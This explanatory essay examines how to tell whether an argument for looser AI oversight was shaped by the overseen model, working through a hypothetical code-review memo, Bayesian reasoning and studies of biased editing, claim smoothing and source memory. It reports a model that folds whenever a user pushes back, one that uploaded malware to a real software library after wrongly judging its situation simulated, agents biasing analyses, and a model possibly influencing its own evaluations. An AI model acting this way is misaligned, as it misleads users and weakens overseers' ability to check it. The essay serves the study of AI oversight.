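# Tracing whether an argument for looser AI oversight came from the overseen model

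## Why the source of an argument matters, and what counts as the model's part in it

Staff at companies that build AI systems oversee them by reading the code a model writes, testing the model before release, monitoring it in use and limiting what it can reach. The *overseen model* is the system whose monitoring, testing or restriction is under discussion. Oversight costs money and slows work down, so eventually someone argues for doing less of it. People who write such arguments now use AI models to draft, summarise and think through ideas, and they may be using the overseen model itself.

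Some people hold that an argument for looser oversight should count for less if the overseen model produced or shaped it. Under this *discounting rule*, the argument may still be correct. People already treat interested parties this way. A builder's report that his own building needs no further inspection may be correct, but a prudent buyer gives it less weight than the same report from a stranger. To apply the rule, someone has to know the argument's *provenance*, meaning how it came to be, including who supplied its idea, wording, framing and evidence. No documented case is known of a company loosening oversight because of its model's argument, and nobody appears to have published a complete scheme for tracing where such an argument came from. Work on the subject therefore relies on hypothetical cases and on methods borrowed from other fields.

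One such invented case is the *review memo*. A company's model writes code, and people review every change before it goes live. An engineer spends an afternoon discussing this arrangement with the model. The next morning, alone, she writes a memo proposing that people review only one in ten of the model's changes. She wrote every word herself, but it is harder to say whether the argument is hers. There is also a prior dispute about whether the argument's source should matter.

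### Whether an argument can stand apart from its source

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The multiplication table is still true when a liar recites it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed this point in terms of probability. He imagined a listener who hears two surprising assertions about rocks and gives a famous geologist's a 90% chance of being true and a teenage delinquent's 10%. If both speakers then present equally good, full technical cases with references that check out, the gap between those probabilities nearly disappears.

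Yudkowsky explained why with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery with probability 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Knowledge of the sprinkler "screens off" knowledge of the night. Arguments stand in the same position between truth and expert opinion: a true claim tends to have good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have seen them. In symbols,

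P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

On this view, a reader who has the review memo and can follow it would learn little more by asking who thought of it.

Some of the memo would pass that test. Suppose reviewers pick one in ten changes at random and always recognise a harmful one. If the model makes ten harmful changes, the reviewers have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching at least one. If it makes only one, they miss it nine times out of ten. Anyone can check this calculation, whether the engineer or the model did it. But the memo's argument also depends on two claims that a reader can't check just by following the reasoning: that the model would make several harmful changes rather than one, and that it can't tell which changes people will read.

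Yudkowsky set similar conditions. The listener must know enough to understand the technical case, and the case must include everything the speaker considered. Even then, he wrote, some reliance on authority remains, because a better authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging a step may require intuitions that come only from decades of experience. An early commenter objected that people rarely present a full technical case to a competent audience, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought it wiser in general to rely on argument over authority where possible. A much later commenter was less sure, because a single flaw can invalidate an argument and a partial check may well miss it.

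The source of an argument matters partly because a speaker can choose what to leave out. Yudkowsky himself made this point in another 2007 essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, in which a clever arguer is hired to sell a box that may or may not hold a diamond and mentions only the signs that favour a diamond. Everything the arguer says is true, but a listener who simply adds up the signs will overpay, because the listener also has to account for the arguer's choice to report each one.

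The economist Paul Milgrom had studied the same problem in 1981 in what he called persuasion games, where a seller can stay silent but cannot lie. A buyer who knows that the seller has the information can treat silence as bad news, so the seller does best to disclose. This result depends on the buyer knowing what there was to disclose, and someone reading the review memo doesn't know that. If the memo has no paragraph on near misses, there may have been none, or they may never have come up in the afternoon's conversation.

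A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, applies this worry to AI. Its author suggests that a capable model often wouldn't need outright lies to persuade people, because it could emphasize some evidence and leave out the rest, but admits to not having justified this very strongly. In the post's main scenario, an AI tries to convince a politician that a longtime adviser is disloyal. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, he or she gets the weakest counterarguments available. Six other sources corroborate the charge, but all of them trace back in some way to the same AI. The scenario makes the strong assumption that the model is trying hard to deceive, but the problem with the six sources remains without it, because agreement between sources adds weight only to the extent that they are independent.

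The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's diagram has a single arrow, from the truth of a claim to the argument for it, but a convincing argument can also result from the skill of someone determined to argue for the claim. With two possible causes, a different example from the same essay applies. When two dice are rolled, the first is no evidence about the second unless you also know their sum. Similarly, an author's identity may be no evidence about whether looser review is safe until there is a convincing argument for it. After that, learning that a skilled advocate wrote the argument makes the claim less likely to be true, because the advocate's skill already explains why the argument exists. The argument screens off its source when a reader can check everything that bears on the conclusion, including whatever the author omitted. The less the reader can check, the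 more the source matters.

### What the source does to the numbers

An example with invented figures shows the size of the effect. Before reading any argument, a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that reviewing one change in ten is safe. If it is safe, there is an 80% chance that a convincing argument for it will appear. If it is unsafe, an ordinary author still has a 20% chance of producing a convincing argument, since people make persuasive mistakes, and a capable advocate has a 70% chance.

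The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for the ordinary author and 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, for the advocate. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by this ratio to give the odds after it. The manager starts at odds of 3 to 7, a probability of 30%. A convincing memo from an ordinary author raises her odds to 12 to 7, or 63%. The same memo from the advocate raises them only to about 3.4 to 7, or 33%.

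The manager reads the same words in both cases, but in one she concludes that the change is probably safe and in the other that it probably is not. The advocate's memo is weak evidence because the advocate would probably have written something just as convincing if the change had been dangerous. Being better at defending true conclusions would not help the advocate much. If its chance of writing a convincing memo for a safe change rose from 0.8 to 0.95, and its chance for a dangerous one stayed at 0.7, the manager would still be only 37% confident that the change is safe.

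The figure of 0.7 rests on the large assumption that the model argues for looser review whether or not looser review is safe. An AI does not necessarily behave this way. If a model were capable and candid, and would produce a convincing case for an unsafe proposal only one time in ten, its memo would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and should bring the manager's estimate to 77%, higher than the human author's memo would. So the rule depends either on a belief about the model's dispositions or on having no good way to learn them.

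A model with no hidden aims may still behave like the advocate, simply because it is obliging. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* (2026), a review of recent Anthropic models, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gives useful corrections when asked but consistently gives in when he pushes back. The model, which he uses as an editor, described the pattern as looking for a reading in which the user is right and then treating that as having been convinced. If the engineer began her afternoon by asking for help making the case for sampling, a model like that would have helped her make it, safe or not.

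The model may also be sincerely wrong. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave, warns that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values it is unaware of, and that Claude may talk itself into an unusual action through a series of plausible-looking steps. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) recounts a later case of this, in which Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was dealing with a simulated internet, and that it could and should upload malware to a public software library to finish a task. The library was real, and the malware came down within the hour. A model that reasons its way to a convenient error can pass that reasoning on to a colleague in good faith, but its good faith does not make the colleague's memo more reliable.

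Discounting the review memo can also be a mistake. The overseen model may have more information than anyone about the code it writes, and if the memo is right, a company that discounts it will keep paying people to read harmless changes. Anthropic similarly concedes that it may be imposing controls on Claude that it would regret if it could better verify that Claude is trustworthy. The example also assumes that the manager knows who wrote the memo, and the two answers become more similar as she becomes less sure.

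### Five kinds of involvement

Saying that a model produced an argument can mean that it supplied the wording, the idea, the framing, the choice of what to include, or the evidence. These are not all equally strong reasons to give the argument less weight.

Wording matters least, though most people think of it first. If the engineer had worked everything out and then asked the model to tidy her sentences, the reasons would still be hers. Polish can make a weak case look stronger, so a small discount would still apply. She wrote the text of the review memo alone, so it needs no discount for wording.

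The idea is the proposal itself, or the main reason for it. She may have arrived that afternoon only annoyed at the backlog and left with the idea of sampling. A reader can judge an idea on its merits wherever it came from, provided he can also think of the alternatives. The model could have suggested reviewing every change to sensitive files and sampling the rest, for example, but if it didn't, that option probably won't appear in the memo.

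Framing is harder to notice. An author who asks how many reviews the company can do without will write a different memo from one who asks what the worst unreviewed change could do, though both may be honest and cite the same figures. A conversation with the model can determine which question an author answers, even if it contributes no claim that she could later identify as the model's.

A clever arguer misleads by choosing which facts to present. Suppose the company's records show eight quiet months and two bad weeks, and the model, asked for a summary, dwelt on the quiet months. Every figure in the memo will be correct. To find the fault, a reader has to search the records for what the memo left out, which is much more work than checking what it included.

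The model may also have produced the evidence for the argument, by writing the tests its code passed or sorting past changes into harmful and harmless. The review memo depends on the model in a way its author could not avoid, even by never consulting the model, because the record of safe changes is a record of the model's own behaviour while people were reading every change. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is observing it. If a model does not, its conduct under full review is a poor guide to its conduct when people read a tenth of its work.

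### The counterfactual test

One definition covers all five. An argument is *model-shaped* if it would have been absent, or materially different, had its author not used the overseen model. This includes the case in which the model's only contribution was to persuade the engineer to leave out a section on past failures. It excludes trivial uses, such as correcting her spelling, because the memo would have made the same argument without them.

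A sensible standard for "materially" is whether the difference could have changed a reader's decision. Plenty of harmless help counts as shaping by that standard. For example, a model that spotted an arithmetical error in the engineer's draft has shaped her argument and improved it. The standard determines which arguments the discounting rule applies to. The size of the discount should depend on the kind of involvement and on what is known about the model.

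The test can also clear a memo whose idea came from the model. Suppose the model suggested sampling on Tuesday, and a colleague would have suggested it on Wednesday. The memo would have been the same without the model, so the test clears it. This is less of a defect than it sounds, because if the proposal was going to reach the manager anyway, by a route independent of the model, the model's part in it is little evidence of whether the proposal is safe. If the colleague would also have included a list of past bugs, the two memos would differ materially, and the test would flag the actual memo.

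The serious problem is that nobody can run the test on a single memo. The engineer either consulted the model or did not, and nobody can observe what she would have written otherwise. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical researchers usually get around it by giving a drug to some patients at random and comparing the groups. A company could do the same with proposals, randomly choosing which authors can use the model, and might learn that access makes authors, say, twice as likely to recommend looser review. That result would be useful, but as an average it would not show whether this engineer would have written this memo without the model. Her own answer would be a guess. People can gather only indirect evidence: her recollection, the stored conversation, or the conclusions of others who considered the question without seeing the model's argument. Having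 others work through the question this way is different from having them check the argument after they have seen it.

### Claude's constitution

Claude openly contributed to one prominent public document about its own oversight, the constitution Anthropic published for it in January 2026. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. In one long section, the company asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight and, for now, to put this above its other ethical commitments.

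According to Anthropic's acknowledgements, several Claude models gave feedback on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text for the human authors. Even this unusually frank disclosure settles little about the models' influence. Some people are credited with specific parts: Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of several sections, including the one on safety, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on the model's nature. The models' credit is general, so it shows that they supplied wording but not where. Their feedback may also have affected ideas, framing or selection, and a reader cannot tell from the credit whether the passages on oversight would read differently if their authors had worked without Claude.

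A discounting rule would not apply to most of the document, because most of it asks Claude to accept oversight. The rule would apply to the passages that anticipate less oversight. In these, Anthropic says it expects its standard of safe behaviour to become less restrictive as research matures, and promises to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. There is no sign that a Claude model proposed either statement, and human authors had good reason to write both unprompted.

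The constitution also permits the kind of argument a discounting rule is meant for. Claude may express strong disagreement with a form of oversight through channels its overseers would endorse, as long as it tries to influence them only by legitimate means, without deception or manipulation. A commenter in *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, saw a danger in giving a system such complicated goals, because its developers can no longer treat a failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign. If a model's objection to oversight may be reasonable dissent, its overseers have to decide how much weight to give it.

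Anthropic faces a version of that decision whenever it asks Claude what it thinks of its constitution. The company hopes Claude will agree and says it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree after genuine reflection, but it does not want Claude's safety "to be contingent on Claude accepting this reasoning". That caution is justified because, as Anthropic explains in its announcement of the constitution, Claude uses the text to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train later versions of Claude. A model trained this way will tend to approve of the document whether or not the document is sound, so its approval, much like the advocate's memo, has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

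The models' own answers have included the same point. For its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the report on tests that accompanied that model, Anthropic showed four models the full constitution and asked each of them 25 times whether it endorsed it. An online summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, gives the figures. All of Mythos Preview's answers endorsed the document in the opening sentence and mentioned the circularity of judging a document it was trained on. Claude Opus 4.6's answers consistently endorsed the text, but only 13 of the 25 mentioned the circularity. Explicit endorsements appeared in 48% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 16% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. One cannot tell whether a higher rate reflects better judgement or more thorough training without knowing how heavily each model's training drew on the document.

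The models' criticisms are more interesting than their approval. When asked for the weakest provision, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 most often chose the framework for accepting human correction, because it is unstable to ask a model to defer to oversight while hoping that it agrees with the reasons. Overseen models were criticizing the case for their own oversight, which is close to the situation the discounting rule is meant to cover. But the constitution raises the same difficulty in its closing discussion of open problems. The models had just read that discussion and may have trained on it, and Anthropic's writers had worked from drafts that earlier Claude models helped to write. It is probably no longer possible to determine who first thought of the objection.

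Anthropic does not always give way when a model objects. Three instances of Claude Mythos 5.1 read a draft of the model welfare section in their own system card. All three disputed a paragraph stating that Claude's worry about Anthropic shaping its self-reports is not evidence that Anthropic had shaped them. Mowshowitz notes that the claim still appeared in the next model's card.

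## How drafting, summarising and brainstorming hide the model's part

Readers of Claude's constitution know that Claude helped to write it. An internal memo rarely has an acknowledgements page, so its readers see only the finished text. How much they can work out about the model's part depends on whether the author used it for editing, summarising, brainstorming or data analysis. The contributions that matter most to a discounting rule tend to leave the fewest traces.

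### Drafting and editing

Someone who asks a model to edit supplies a draft, or at least an argument, and expects the same argument back in better words. The result may keep some marks of the model's style. If the model changed only the wording, it matters little that its part is hidden. But an edit can also change the framing, such as how strongly the text supports its conclusion or even which side it takes, and a reader who has only the edited version can't see that change.

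*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study, measured how often this happens. The researchers gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. Eight of the models have downloadable weights, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. One task was to turn an argument into a social media post, and the other was to improve an existing post in response to requests such as "Write a more polished version". The models had a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. Each model produced fifteen versions of every text.

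The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using classifiers that compare it with known examples of both sides. They then subtracted the original's score from the edited version's. Most models shifted posts in a consistent direction on most topics, and the directions were similar across models. If the models had only polished the posts, the differences would have averaged about zero. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the edits shifted posts in favour of positions including gun control and feminism, and against others including atheism and the death penalty.

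The researchers counted posts that changed sides altogether separately from the main analysis, reasoning that a user would probably notice and refuse to publish them. The table shows how often such posts occurred with Google's Gemma 3 12B and with GPT-5.6 Luna. The first two topics come from the improvement task and the last two from the drafting task.

| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | Luna: against → in favour | Luna: in favour → against |
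|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Nearly all of these flips go one way, whereas careless editing would flip posts both ways. Some come from missed sarcasm. One author mocked alarm about cracking ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, removed the hashtag and returned an earnest warning, which moved the post's score from 0.21 to 0.97.

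The classifiers agree with human labels on about 87% of the posts, and their scores partly reflect tone. A post by someone nervous about becoming a vicar counted as more hostile to atheism once a model had added a request for prayers. Gemma also made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which looks more like general enthusiasm than politics. When the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, the measured bias moved accordingly, so the scores do respond to viewpoint. But polished prose may still score as more favourable whatever its subject.

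Enthusiasm would be enough to affect the review memo. An engineer who wrote that sampling "might be workable" could get back a memo that calls it a sound plan, and a colleague's warning against it could come back milder. The study did not cover AI oversight, so it is unknown which way a model would push such a memo. Asking the model for its opinion would be unreliable, because across models and topics, models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (r = 0.41) with the direction of their edits, and on atheism the two went in opposite directions.

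Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when many people edit with the same model and read each other's posts. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of his or her original opinion and what others appear to think:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t)).

Here λᵢ is person i's stubbornness, Wᵢⱼ is the influence of person j on person i, and f is the change the AI makes to an opinion when it edits. In a simple version, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, so that each edit moves an opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and the influence each person exerts equals the influence he or she receives, the average opinion eventually moves by the effect of a single round of editing multiplied by

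(1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)).

With λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, this factor is about 2.9, so an edit that moves opinion by two points on a 100-point scale would eventually move it by nearly six. The researchers then simulated edits based on Gemma's measured behaviour on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users. When 60% of users edited with the model, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off effect, the largest result among the settings they tried. This result depends on people averaging what they read and on the model editing every post by the users who adopt it.

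A company's staff are a much smaller network, and nobody has measured this effect in one. Still, the effect suggests how someone who has never opened the AI system could end up with an argument shaped by it. They would need only *exposure*, meaning contact with the system's output on the question, directly or through a colleague or document.

### Summarising

When a model summarises documents that somebody else wrote, it decides which of their contents the reader will see. The summary itself doesn't show which facts and qualifications the model left out. The finished text often keeps citations to the originals, which are a better trace than anything that survives editing because a reader can open the originals and compare. Few readers do, since a summary is meant to save them that trouble.

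Models can drop qualifications when they summarise or rewrite a document. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) used a program to mark 9,184 expressions of certainty or doubt, such as the "possible" in "possible pneumonia", in 1,200 hospital documents. Three models then summarised the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, the models often kept the original degree of certainty less than half the time, and they turned roughly two in five of the marked statements into definite ones. Telling them to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent this. The test used small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also checked a sample of the program's markings and found that 82% were correct.

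Newer systems have a related fault. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied AI systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. They call a claim "smoothed" if the cited documents support part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. To detect smoothing, they extracted each report's main conclusions and searched everything the report cited, once for support and once for qualifications and contrary evidence. A judge then compared each claim with this evidence and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more means the claim is materially misleading.

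On the largest of their four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims scored 3 or more, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. Scores of 5, which include outright invention, were rare. A reader who checked the citations would therefore often find that they supported their sentences, at least in part. To discover the smoothing, the reader would have to look for passages the report had not used. A citation also does not prove that the model read the source. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

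People also overstate findings, but less often than the models tested in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). The paper compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, and compared some of them with summaries by human authors. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. The models date from early 2025, but current systems still commonly smooth over qualifications.

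Summaries can also shift emphasis. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the tone of the original, for instance from neutral to negative, in about 15% of their summaries of news interviews and product reviews. One small model did so in about 35%.

The wording of a doubt affects whether a summary keeps it. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that shortening transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones held steady or became slightly more common. Engineers probably voice many doubts about a model in chat messages. If the same pattern holds there, a summary would be more likely to drop "not sure I'd trust it with this yet" than a "may" from a formal incident report.

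### Brainstorming

In a brainstorming session, a person may contribute only a question and some background knowledge. The model suggests answers, objections and ways of framing the question, and the person uses some of them. If the person then writes the document alone, the central idea and framing can come from the model even though none of the wording does. Readers can't see this from the text, and no citation records it.

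*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran et al., 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems and examines how each system handled what its user wanted. Users often settled their aims by choosing among the system's proposals or building on them, but the systems seldom recorded which parts of the resulting aim came from the user and which from the system. Tools that record edits would not fill this gap when someone remembers an idea and uses it elsewhere.

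Andrew Maynard, an academic who works on risk, documented a case in the summer of 2026 in Future of Being Human's *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing* and a later post, *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. For ten years he had been developing risk innovation, an approach that treats a risk as a threat to something people value. He had been meaning to apply it to the most advanced AI models but had not found the time, so he gave the job to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

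Fable wrote its own account of the work, which took place over two days in July. Fable first read Maynard's work on risk innovation, along with AI companies' safety frameworks, new laws in California and the European Union, and securities filings. Then it produced four concepts for a paper and had three simulated referees score them. The winning concept was based on a finding that AI companies describe risk differently depending on who is asking. Fable turned this into a draft with 110 citations, which Maynard found so tiring that he stopped reading a third of the way through. In the second session, Fable rebuilt the paper around a single risk, persuasion.

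Maynard edited each draft line by line and checked claims and citations until he and Fable reached a sixth draft. He thought Fable had applied his work to the oversight of frontier models in a way that had not occurred to him, and he was not sure he would have arrived at the analysis on his own. He still disliked the writing, so he spent three more days revising the paper without Fable to make it fit his own voice and thinking.

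The revised paper opens with persuasion, which OpenAI listed as a tracked risk in 2023, dropped in 2025 and returned to in 2026 under the name of harmful manipulation, after new laws required companies to publish their plans. The abstract presents the gap between companies' own safety frameworks and the documents they write for regulators as a main finding. The central idea and the story that introduces it both remained after three days of rewriting, though much of the wording changed. Fable may have overstated its part, and Maynard's feedback may have prompted some of the choices it described as its own. Maynard's testimony is better evidence than Fable's account, because he had little reason to credit the model with an idea in his own field.

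The paper argues that companies neglect some risks because those risks are hard to measure or costly to address. This is not an argument for looser oversight, so a discounting rule would not apply to it. But an argument for looser oversight could also begin as a model's proposal and end up in a text in an expert's own voice. Readers know about Fable's part because Maynard told them. An author who didn't disclose the model's part, or who had forgotten which ideas were the model's, could have published the same abstract.

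### Running analyses

When a model runs an analysis, the person supplies data and a question. The model decides what to measure and which records to exclude, writes the code and reports a result. The resulting document contains a number and perhaps a description of the method, both of which a reader can check. It usually omits the other analyses the model tried or could have tried, which hides the model's part in the evidence even if the author credits the model with the calculation.

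Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested whether a model's existing beliefs affect these choices. He first asked four AI agents which propositions were more likely, for example that alcohol causes throat cancer or that COVID-19 vaccination does. All four thought alcohol was the more likely cause. He then gave the agents synthetic data to analyse, changing only the labels between versions of the task and keeping the numbers the same. He did the same with data on election fraud and on the chances of a military attack, for a total of 1,800 runs.

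In the medical task, 20,000 invented health records contained a real harmful effect of an exposure, which an agent could find by adjusting for patients' characteristics before the exposure. The records also included later follow-up visits and medication use, which the exposure can itself affect, so adjusting for them hides part of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis with this mistake in 6% of runs when the exposure was labelled alcohol and 66% when it was labelled vaccination. From the same data, three of the four agents consistently concluded that alcohol was harmful but mostly failed to conclude that the vaccine was.

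To test whether the agents believed that alcohol and vaccines call for different methods, Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake produced a false sign of harm. If the labels alone had determined the method, the agents would still have made the mistake more often for vaccines. Instead, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 preferred the mistaken method only for alcohol, in 12% and 20% of runs respectively, and Opus 4.8 did not prefer it for either. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, meaning that the agents treated evidence differently depending on whether it supported their existing beliefs.

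The effect varied with the model and the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the mistaken analysis, and its yes-or-no conclusions changed little with the labels, except in the election task. When Yang specified which effect he wanted and which variables came after the exposure, the gap between how often GLM-5.2 found alcohol harmful and how often it found the vaccine harmful fell from 88 percentage points to 54. Each agent worked alone in a single session, so a knowledgeable user who questioned its choices might have caught more mistakes.

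None of these tasks concerned AI oversight, but a model gathering evidence for the review memo would have similar discretion. Someone has to decide which past code changes count as harmful, and whether to count a bug that another engineer fixed before it did damage. A model already inclined to judge its own code safe might choose a narrow definition, and the memo would then contain a low figure backed by a respectable method.

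Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, and that teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand. It did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own and had found no evidence of such goals in this one. How reassuring that lack of evidence is depends on the quality of the tests. It is less reassuring if the model helped to repair them, because a published score does not show whether the model fixed a fault in the test or introduced one.

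Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 used a model's judgement as evidence in a safety argument. The company argued that the tasks used to train Opus 4.6 gave it little incentive to seek power. To support this, it had the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the code for each set of tasks and score from 0 to 100 how far it might encourage such behaviour. Apart from a few cases where the grading failed to run, no score was above 18. Anthropic was not proposing to loosen oversight, and Opus 4.5 was not the model under discussion, though its training was similar. The company printed the scoring instructions in a footnote. If it had reported only that the training tasks were narrow, nobody outside the company could have known that a model had supplied part of the evidence.

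### The review memo in each workflow

In the original example, the engineer brainstormed with the model and wrote the memo alone. If she had used the model differently, a reader who suspected its involvement would have needed to look for different signs.

| What she used the model for | What a reader could still detect | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Editing her draft | Claims more confident than the memo's evidence; perhaps a style unlike hers | That her own draft was more doubtful |
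| Summarising the incident records | Two bad weeks missing from the summary, if the reader opens the records | Whether she or the model left them out |
| Brainstorming | Missing alternatives, such as full review of sensitive files | That the model suggested sampling, or that it turned a question about safety into one about cost |
| Analysing past changes | The definition of a harmful change; errors in the calculation, if she attached the code | Other definitions that the model tried and dropped |

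Most of these signs are faults in the argument that people also commit unaided, so they are weak evidence of a model's involvement. The 2025 comparison of scientific summaries gives a rough idea of how weak. It found that the odds of overgeneralising were 4.85 times as high for model summaries as for human ones. If half of a model's summaries overgeneralise, then about 17% of human ones do, which makes an overgeneralisation about 2.9 times as likely in a model's summary. A reader who began with even odds that a model had summarised the incident records would put the chance at about 75% after finding an overgeneralisation, and at about 38% after finding none. Neither result would help with the memo the engineer actually wrote, because the model summarised nothing for her. To learn where the idea of sampling came from, the reader would have to ask her or find a record of the afternoon's conversation.

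## What researchers remember and disclose

The easiest way to find out whether a model supplied the idea behind a memo is to ask the author. Asking can also reveal contributions that aren't visible in the text. But the author has to remember what the model contributed and be willing to disclose it. Researchers have tested both people's memory and their willingness to disclose, though never with arguments about AI oversight.

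### Remembering whose idea it was

Psychologists distinguish memory of content from *source memory*, the memory of where an idea or text came from. An engineer can remember exactly what her memo proposes and still be wrong about who first suggested it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when some of the material comes from a chatbot.

Their 184 participants, all in the United States or Britain, first listed five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each idea was a few keywords long. They worked alone on half the problems and copied ideas from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for the other half. They then expanded each of their 40 ideas into a sentence, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. This produced all four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI sentences.

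About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, did the same for the wording, and rated their confidence in each answer. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory. The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

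| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The second row is the relevant one for the review memo, since the model may have suggested sampling and the engineer may have written it up alone the next morning. Participants who wrote up a chatbot's idea themselves later claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time, so they did worse than chance. They were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

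According to the source monitoring framework, the leading theory of source memory, people work out where a memory came from by examining its qualities, such as sensory details, time and place, emotions, and traces of the mental effort that produced it. When those qualities don't distinguish between sources, people rely on cruder cues, such as how easily the idea comes to mind. Someone who turns three words from a chatbot into a sentence remembers working on the idea and can easily conclude that they thought of it. Even without AI, people in brainstorming experiments sometimes claim others' ideas without realising it.

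The test's design probably strengthened the effect. Participants saw the finished sentences but not the original keywords, and 58% said that writing style had sometimes helped them decide. If a sentence sounded like their own, many may have assumed the idea was theirs too. This would explain why accuracy was high when the idea and sentence shared a source and low when they did not. It also suggests that some of the 92.4% came from participants who answered "mine" out of habit and happened to be right. Zindulka and colleagues used a second model to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that participants who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea only 39% of the time, compared with 62% for the wording. The engineer would face the same misleading cue, because everything in her memo sounds like her.

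As a rough estimate, these figures suggest that even an honest engineer's answer would be much stronger evidence if she credited the model than if she credited herself. Suppose the manager thinks the idea of sampling is equally likely to have come from the engineer or the model, and that the engineer is honest but remembers no better than the participants did. Participants who had written the sentence themselves called the idea their own 92.4% of the time when it was, and 62.3% of the time when it was not. If the engineer says the idea was hers, the likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5, and the manager's estimate of the probability that it came from the model falls from 50% to 40%. If she says it came from the model, the estimate rises to 83%, because participants seldom credited the AI with their own ideas in sentences they had written.

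The engineer might well remember better than the participants did. They were paid online volunteers with 40 tiny ideas to keep apart, and nothing depended on their answers. She had one long conversation about a subject she cares about and wrote her memo the next day. But the participants only had to remember whether they had copied an idea from a chatbot. In a real conversation, the engineer might complain about the backlog, the model might mention spot checks, and she might propose a figure of one in ten. Even with a perfect memory, she might find it hard to say whose idea that was. Her manager also may not ask until the proposal comes up for a decision weeks later.

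### Analysts who followed a coin flip

Someone who remembers using a model may still not think to mention it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic trial published in October, examined how far an AI agent can steer an expert's analysis and how much of that influence shows up in the expert's own account.

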